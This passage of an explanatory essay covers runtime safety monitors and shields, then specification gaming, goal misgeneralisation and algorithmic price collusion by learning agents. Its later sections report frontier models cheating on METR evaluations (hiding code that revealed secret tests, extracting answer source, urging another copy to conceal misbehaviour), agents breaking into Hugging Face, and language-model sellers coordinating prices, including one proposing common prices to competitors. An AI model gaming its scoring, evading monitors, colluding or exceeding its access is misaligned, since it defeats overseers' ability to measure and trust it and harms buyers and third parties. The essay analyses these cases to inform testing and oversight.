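*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a small simulated world where an agent must reach a goal across slippery ground beside lava. Before training, a program uses a model of the world to calculate how likely each action is to lead to the lava. It then hides the riskier actions, which keeps the agent a minimum distance from the lava. The experiments used risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001.

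These small risks can add up, as MCAS's trim movements did. If an agent took 100 actions, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of an accident, the chance of at least one accident would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

The lava world comes with a complete model, which a real robot rarely has. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model from the agent's own experience and finds a trade-off between safety and exploration. A shield that allows only actions known to be safe prevents the agent from collecting the data that would show other actions are also safe. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one set of data to enlarge the shield and a separate set to certify it. This is sensible because certifying the larger region with the same data used to choose it would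 tend to make it look safer than it is.

Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, report that a Simplex design kept a mobile robot safe when they introduced faults and when the main controller was a program trained to imitate examples. Their design chooses between several backups, because a single backup often has a small certified region and the monitor would keep interrupting the main controller at the edge of that region. The result is encouraging for one robot following a path. A car in city traffic would need a model of what other people might do, and a shield or backup would be only as good as that model.

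### When the backup is dangerous, or there are several

A 5 g pull-up is dangerous when an F-16 is taking fuel from a tanker, flying too slowly or already at too high an angle of attack. Auto GCAS must not act in these situations or during a landing. Each exception removes some protection to prevent a worse accident. A backup that stops a car has exceptions too, because a stationary car can be a hazard, as it was when the robotaxis stopped.

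Most aircraft cannot stop in the air. Designers of fixed-wing drones sometimes have the drone fly in a safe circle instead, but then somebody has to make sure the circle is clear of other traffic.

Adding monitors creates conflicts between them. Suppose a drone has one monitor that stops it hitting the ground and another that keeps it inside a permitted area. Near a hillside at the boundary, the turn that avoids the hill may take the drone out of the area. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular system that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, even if this may break the other limit. The alternative is a single program that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying both limits. It can find better solutions, but it costs far more and takes longer to develop. The US Air Force has used this second approach in a combined system for avoiding both the ground and other aircraft.

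Monitors in different aircraft can also interfere with each other. Like TCAS, the F-16's air-to-air system therefore coordinates the two aircraft, mainly through data links, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base. Amy Burns, a manager at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Warrior Maven that the aircraft exchange data 20 times a second and coordinate a joint manoeuvre. US exchanges had no such coordination when they halted trading in shares one at a time in 2015.

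*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) proposes contracts for systems with several controllers. Each contract states what a component guarantees about its output if its inputs meet certain conditions, and engineers check that each component's guarantees meet the next one's conditions. This works well inside one machine, where the same team can read every contract, but is less helpful when the other monitor belongs to a different company.

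### Is a small monitor easier to trust?

The main argument for runtime assurance is that the monitor is small enough for engineers to examine thoroughly. The braking monitor is one inequality with two constants. It gets no harder to check when the main controller grows from a few lines of code to a neural network with millions of parameters, and engineers don't have to check it again when they update that controller's software.

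A monitor's guarantee applies to its model, and the model can be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues accept this objection and suggest modelling a range of conditions instead of a single one. If the car might brake at anything between 3 and 6 metres per second squared, the designer uses 3. The monitor is then safe on the wet road, but it also requires a 45-metre gap on a dry one, 71 per cent more than necessary. On ice, where braking might fall to 1 metre per second squared, the gap would have to be 120 metres. No fixed value is both safe everywhere and practical in traffic, so a real car would have to estimate its grip as it drives, and that estimate could also be wrong.

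A second monitor could check the first, but it would need a model too. Hobbs and colleagues also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole task, because the extra parts can fail and must also be tested.

The case for the small monitor still seems stronger, because its important assumptions are easy to find. An engineer who reads "a = 6" can ask what happens in the rain. In a trained network, the same assumption would be spread over the parameters, so engineers might not think to question it.

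Finding the assumption is useful only if somebody then tests it. Engineers could leave the monitor unchanged, halve the track's grip and make the main controller accelerate at the worst moment. Testing on a dry track with a main controller that behaves perfectly would reveal very little. For Auto GCAS, engineers could shift the stored map or feed in a slowly drifting position, then see whether the integrity checks detect the error before the aircraft gets too low to recover.

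## What changes when the rule is learned, from racing games to language-model agents

People wrote the booksellers' pricing factors and the car's braking limit, and they could reread them when something went wrong. When a system learns its rule, people write only an objective, such as a score, and training adjusts the system until it scores well. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. Designers can choose the wrong objective, or choose the right one and still get a rule that no longer achieves it when conditions change.

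| What went wrong | What people wrote | Example | Score at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known rule had unforeseen consequences | The rule | The two booksellers | None |
| Training met a known objective in an unintended way (specification gaming) | The objective | A racing boat | High |
| A learned goal departed from the intended one in new conditions (goal misgeneralisation) | The objective | A character in a coin game | Low |

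### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent (a program that acts by itself) that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent learned to steer its boat in a wide circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

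The designers could have predicted this by asking which points a boat could collect more than once, then doing a little arithmetic. Suppose the course has 30 targets and takes 150 seconds (both numbers are invented), so a racing boat hits a target every 5 seconds. If a boat instead circles past three targets that each return after T seconds, it hits one every T/3 seconds. Circling therefore scores faster whenever T is less than 15.

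Points for intermediate steps are a common way to speed up training, because a reward only at the finish teaches the agent nothing until it gets there. DeepMind (2020) points out that such rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". This means giving each position a value Φ, such as the distance covered along the course, and rewarding only the change:

reward for a move = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

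If the reward for each move is the value of the new position minus the value of the old one, a boat that circles back to its starting point earns a total of zero, however many circles it makes. If the agent discounts later rewards, the value of the new position must be discounted by the same factor. OpenAI's suggestions included learning from human demonstrations and having people judge some of the runs.

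### A character that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, another simple video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

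The reward was correct this time, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so nothing in training favoured the first over the second. A failure like this can look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which such an agent trained on 100,000 different levels that varied the obstacles but never the position of the coin. The agent then got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with moved coins, but a baseline agent managed 55.50 per cent, and the small difference might only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

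Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the result. If an agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it in about half of those levels, it misses only about 1 per cent of the total reward, which was evidently enough to make the difference. In a repeat of the experiment, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere.

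To see what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, so it was apparently moving right rather than looking for the wall. But the part of the network that estimates how promising a situation is gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses the agent's moves.

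Their definition separates goal misgeneralisation from plain incompetence by comparing whether an agent's path is better explained by pursuit of some goal or by a mechanical rule with no goal. If the reward is low and the goal explanation fits better, the case counts as goal misgeneralisation. In a small grid world, one agent went to the goal's old position, and its path was about 8 million times more probable under the goal explanation than under the mechanical one. Another agent got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point, and the mechanical explanation fitted its path slightly better. The researchers concede that this calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

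### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a close counterpart to the booksellers' programs. Two programs sell similar products, each with a cost of 1 per unit, and in every period they simultaneously choose from 15 prices. If both charge the competitive price, about 1.47, neither could earn more in that period by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, which maximises their combined profit, is about 1.92.

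Each program uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how valuable each action seems in each situation. The situation s is the pair of prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After charging price a and earning profit π, the program sees the new situation s′ and updates one entry, as Calvano and colleagues set out:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (π + δ × highest Q in s′)

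The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ is the weight given to future profits. If α = 0.15, δ = 0.95, the old entry is 6.0, the profit is 0.32 and the best entry in the new situation is 6.4, then the new entry is 0.85 × 6.0 + 0.15 × (0.32 + 6.08) = 6.06.

At first, the programs choose prices at random, and over time they increasingly choose the price with the highest entry. In the version that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, about two-thirds of choices were still random after 100,000 periods, and 2 per cent after a million. Nobody programmed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

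They nevertheless learned to charge more than the competitive price. The researchers measured this by the profit gain, which is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It ranged from 70 to 90 per cent across the learning settings tested and averaged 85 per cent in the main version. It fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

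#### A forced price cut

The high prices might have arisen only because the programs had not learned that undercutting was profitable. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price too, and then both returned to their old prices, usually over the next five to seven periods. This response made the first cut unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

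Both programs commonly ended up charging 1.78. Under the simulation's demand formula, each then earns 0.323 a period. A seller that cuts to 1.61 earns 0.355 for one period, a gain of 0.032. The rival then cuts its price to about 1.54. In a period when both charge that, each earns 0.250. The loss of 0.073 compared with charging 1.78 is more than twice the gain from the cut.

Unlike the booksellers' loop, this one is stable. In 92 per cent of sessions, prices returned to their usual level from every possible starting pair, so these programs would pass a test for runaway prices. A ceiling such as the $200 limit for the fly book would not help much either, because 1.78 is only 21 per cent above the competitive price and looks ordinary.

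This also doesn't fit the definition of specification gaming well, because the objective was the seller's own profit and the seller achieved it. The harm falls on buyers, whose interests the objective left out, much as a data centre's voltage counter protected the data centre but harmed the grid.

### Doubts about speed and robustness

With settings in the middle of the range, learning took 850,000 periods on average, or 97 years if prices change once an hour. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) argue in *Artificial Collusion* that Q-learning finds such outcomes only on timescales irrelevant to a company. They add that the sellers must start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings and choice of prices, and that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement.

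The objection about speed has weakened. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer method, in which neural networks apply what they learn from one price to nearby prices. In the same simplified market, its programs could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or about six years if prices change hourly. In 36 per cent of simulations, they had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. Without such punishments, a cut would typically have gained only hundredths of a per cent. Six years is still long for a business, though prices in Calvano's simulations began to rise well before learning was complete.

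A company could also train its program in a simulation before using it. To test this, Calvano and colleagues matched trained programs with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent, because each pair had learned its own way of coordinating, but it recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Advance training would therefore make cooperation faster to reach, but not immediate.

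The objection about synchronisation has held up better. Calvano's sellers kept prices high despite different costs and fluctuating demand, but when a third seller entered and left at random, the profit gain fell below 60 per cent and cutting prices was often profitable. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, describes an experiment in which a faster-learning program exploited a Q-learning program instead of cooperating with it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence that real companies commonly use Q-learning, and cites simulations in which enough random exploration eliminated the high prices.

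#### High prices without punishment

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) relays a distinction between "genuine" collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain the high price, and "spurious" collusion, in which the programs merely have not learned that undercutting would be more profitable. Spurious collusion should disappear as the programs learn more, but this can take a very long time. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) shows that Q-learning programs with no memory of past prices eventually reach the competitive outcome if they explore enough. The time needed grows faster than exponentially as the programs give more weight to the future.

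One suspected cause of this kind of collusion is that Q-learning updates only its estimate for the price it has just charged, so its estimates for other prices go out of date. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a proof that updating all the estimates at once prevents the collusion.

Programs that ignore their rivals can also arrive at high prices. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 10 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If each chooses the best price given the other's, both charge 3.33. Now suppose each program estimates demand only from its own past prices and sales, and the two prices happen to have moved together. When both prices rise by 1, each seller loses two sales because of its own increase and gains one because of its rival's. Each program therefore estimates its demand as 10 − p, for which the best price is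 5, the same as the monopoly price.

Neither program can threaten the other. Like the booksellers' software, each treats the rival's price as independent of its own when it is not. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) studies sellers of this kind and reviews other work in which a similar error pushed prices above the competitive level. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that well-designed algorithms can also produce high prices without threats. If so, a regulator that looks only for punishments will miss some cases that cost buyers money.

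#### Sellers built on language models

A large language model is a program trained on vast amounts of text, so a seller built on one does not start from a blank table. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put pairs of GPT-4 agents into a market much like Calvano's. Each agent read the recent prices and profits, wrote notes for its next turn and set a price. Within 300 periods, the agents were charging well above the competitive level. Agents reminded that undercutting usually sells more units set lower prices, but still above that level. The agents mentioned the risk of a price war in their notes.

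This is the strongest answer to the complaint about speed, since 300 price changes at one an hour take less than two weeks. The outcome also depends on phrases in the instructions that a shopkeeper might consider harmless. The experiments used a simulated market and a model that is now old, so the exact prices mean little for current systems.

Newer models can also write to each other. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated vending machines, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had contacted its competitors to propose common prices. This is closer to an ordinary cartel than anything Calvano's programs did. It would also be easier for a court to deal with than silent coordination, because the messages could be used to prove it.

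### Frontier models that exploit their scoring

Language-model agents plan over many steps, so they are not strictly reactive systems. But their training rewards high scores, as the boat's did, and people then measure their abilities with automatic scoring. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the most advanced models, encountered this in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Instead of solving some of them, GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task did not allow. In one case, it hid code that revealed the secret tests in its intermediate submissions.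 In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

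An invented example shows why counting cheating as success can matter so much. Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of 4-hour tasks without cheating, 60 per cent of 8-hour tasks, 40 per cent of 16-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 32-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to 50 per cent at about 11 hours. Counting cheating as success might raise the four rates to 90, 85, 80 and 75 per cent. The rate then falls by only 5 points with each doubling of task length, and would reach 50 per cent after five more doublings, at about 1,000 hours. METR fits a curve rather than a straight line, but a flatter trend has the same effect.

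METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The lowest could be too high if some cheating went undetected, or too low if the model could have honestly completed some of the tasks it cheated on. OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR had already reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 runs on one set of research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 on a broader set. METR suspected the rates differed because o3 could read the scoring program in the first set. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered coding tasks to make the automatic checks contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. In one version, GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the time.

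Exploiting a score can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation scored them.

### One problem or several?

All these failures are arguably one problem, because each shows a gap between what somebody specified and what they wanted. The booksellers wanted competitive prices but specified rules that multiplied each other's prices, and OpenAI wanted its agent to race but rewarded it for points. The gap appears even in CoinRun, where the reward was right, because the training levels were part of the specification and never separated the coin from the right-hand wall.

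A theorem in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* suggests that such gaps are common. A stand-in objective is unhackable if raising it can never lower the true one. If a system may choose among its actions with any probabilities, a stand-in is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviour in the same order as the true objective, or if one of the two gives all behaviour the same score. Almost every useful stand-in therefore has some flaw. The theorem does not show how easily a system will find the flaw during training, and unhackable stand-ins are possible in more cases if the system has only a limited set of behaviours.

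The main argument on the other side is that training searches for these gaps, whereas a fixed rule only meets them. Suppose one strategy in a million exploits a fault in the scoring. A designer who writes down a single strategy for other reasons has a one-in-a-million chance of picking it. If training tries ten million different strategies and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it finds at least one exploit is:

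1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 99.995 per cent

Real training moves towards strategies that score better rather than drawing them at random, so a rare fault in a scoring system is much more dangerous than an equally rare fault in the surroundings of a fixed rule. The danger grows as training gets better at finding high scores. Falsification is a similar search, except that engineers want to find the failures.

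This argument seems right about the boat and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not cover CoinRun. The researchers moved the coin after training had ended, so the agent was applying a fixed rule in new conditions, much as the 737 MAX's trim software did when it received a false sensor reading. Some written rules are also searched for gaps, because a trader or an attacker who works out a rule can look for ways to exploit it. It is more useful for an engineer to ask whether anything is being rewarded for finding the gap, which can happen with both learned and written rules.

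### Which tests and limits carry over

Tests that need only the system's inputs and outputs also work for learned rules. Engineers can run a pricing network against a rival that reacts, search for inputs that make it fail, or count trials without a failure. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand a company's pricing program and test it in a copy of its market, which they could never do with a human manager. A forced price cut would be a natural first test. The results would apply only to the version tested, so they may soon be out of date if the program keeps learning.

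Limits such as price ceilings, braking monitors and shields also carry over, but they have to stay out of the training objective. If the system gets more reward when a monitor fails to detect something, training will favour behaviour that the monitor misses.

For this reason METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught and reported it. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to hide it. A monitor therefore needs regular checks with deliberately planted faults.

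Other methods, such as multiplying the booksellers' factors or calculating string stability from a car's two response settings, need a rule that people can read. Proofs about neural networks can partly replace these methods, but only for requirements that someone has thought to state.

A learned rule can be hard to understand even when every part of it is available. Calvano and colleagues had every entry of every table and knew what each program would do in all 225 situations. They still struggled to describe the strategies, which differed from session to session and showed no recognisable pattern even among pairs that had settled on the same prices. They could, however, follow the prices from all 225 starting points and check where they ended up. This test covered every case but did not explain the strategies, and it becomes impossible long before a table reaches the size of a language model.

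Learned rules also need their own tests, the most important of which is to vary whatever stayed constant in training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. This is hard because somebody has to notice what stayed constant. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem. Nothing in its training had shown whether colour or shape mattered, and the designers might not have realised that they needed to decide.

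To deal with specification gaming, testers can hide the scoring program, as the o3 results suggest, or set tasks that have no honest solution. A separate measure of what people want also helps, provided it is never used in training. For the boat, its finishing position would have been enough.

### Learned agents in groups

An agent that passes all of these tests alone can behave differently alongside other agents. Calvano's re-matched sellers show that even testing an agent with one partner is little help in predicting how it will behave with the next, and that the result may change as the pair adapts. A hundred separately trained programs can form 4,950 pairs, not counting larger groups.

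Using one model everywhere reduces the number of combinations but makes the agents' errors coincide, as shared settings did for Virginia's data centres and shared software did for Waymo's cars. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* cites a 2026 result by Cao and Hu that sellers who rely on the same AI model can end up charging more than the competitive price because it gives them correlated advice. Copies of a model may also help one another in unwanted ways. The incidents OpenAI reported to METR include attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

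*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer research institute in Berlin, describes what such groups might do in an electricity market. For example, the agents might all buy or sell at once, keep prices high without an agreement, or develop their own ways of communicating. These scenarios were reasoned out rather than observed, so they help in choosing what to test but don't show how often such behaviour would occur.

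Field evidence is scarce, and the best of it comes from German petrol stations. Frick summarises a study by Assad and colleagues, who estimated how pricing software affected stations' profit margins. Where nearby competitors had adopted the software, margins rose gradually by almost a third over a couple of years. A station's margin did not change significantly when it alone had adopted the software, so a trial at a single station would have missed the effect. The companies did not disclose how their programs worked, so the cause of the rise could be learned punishment, a shared supplier or something simpler.
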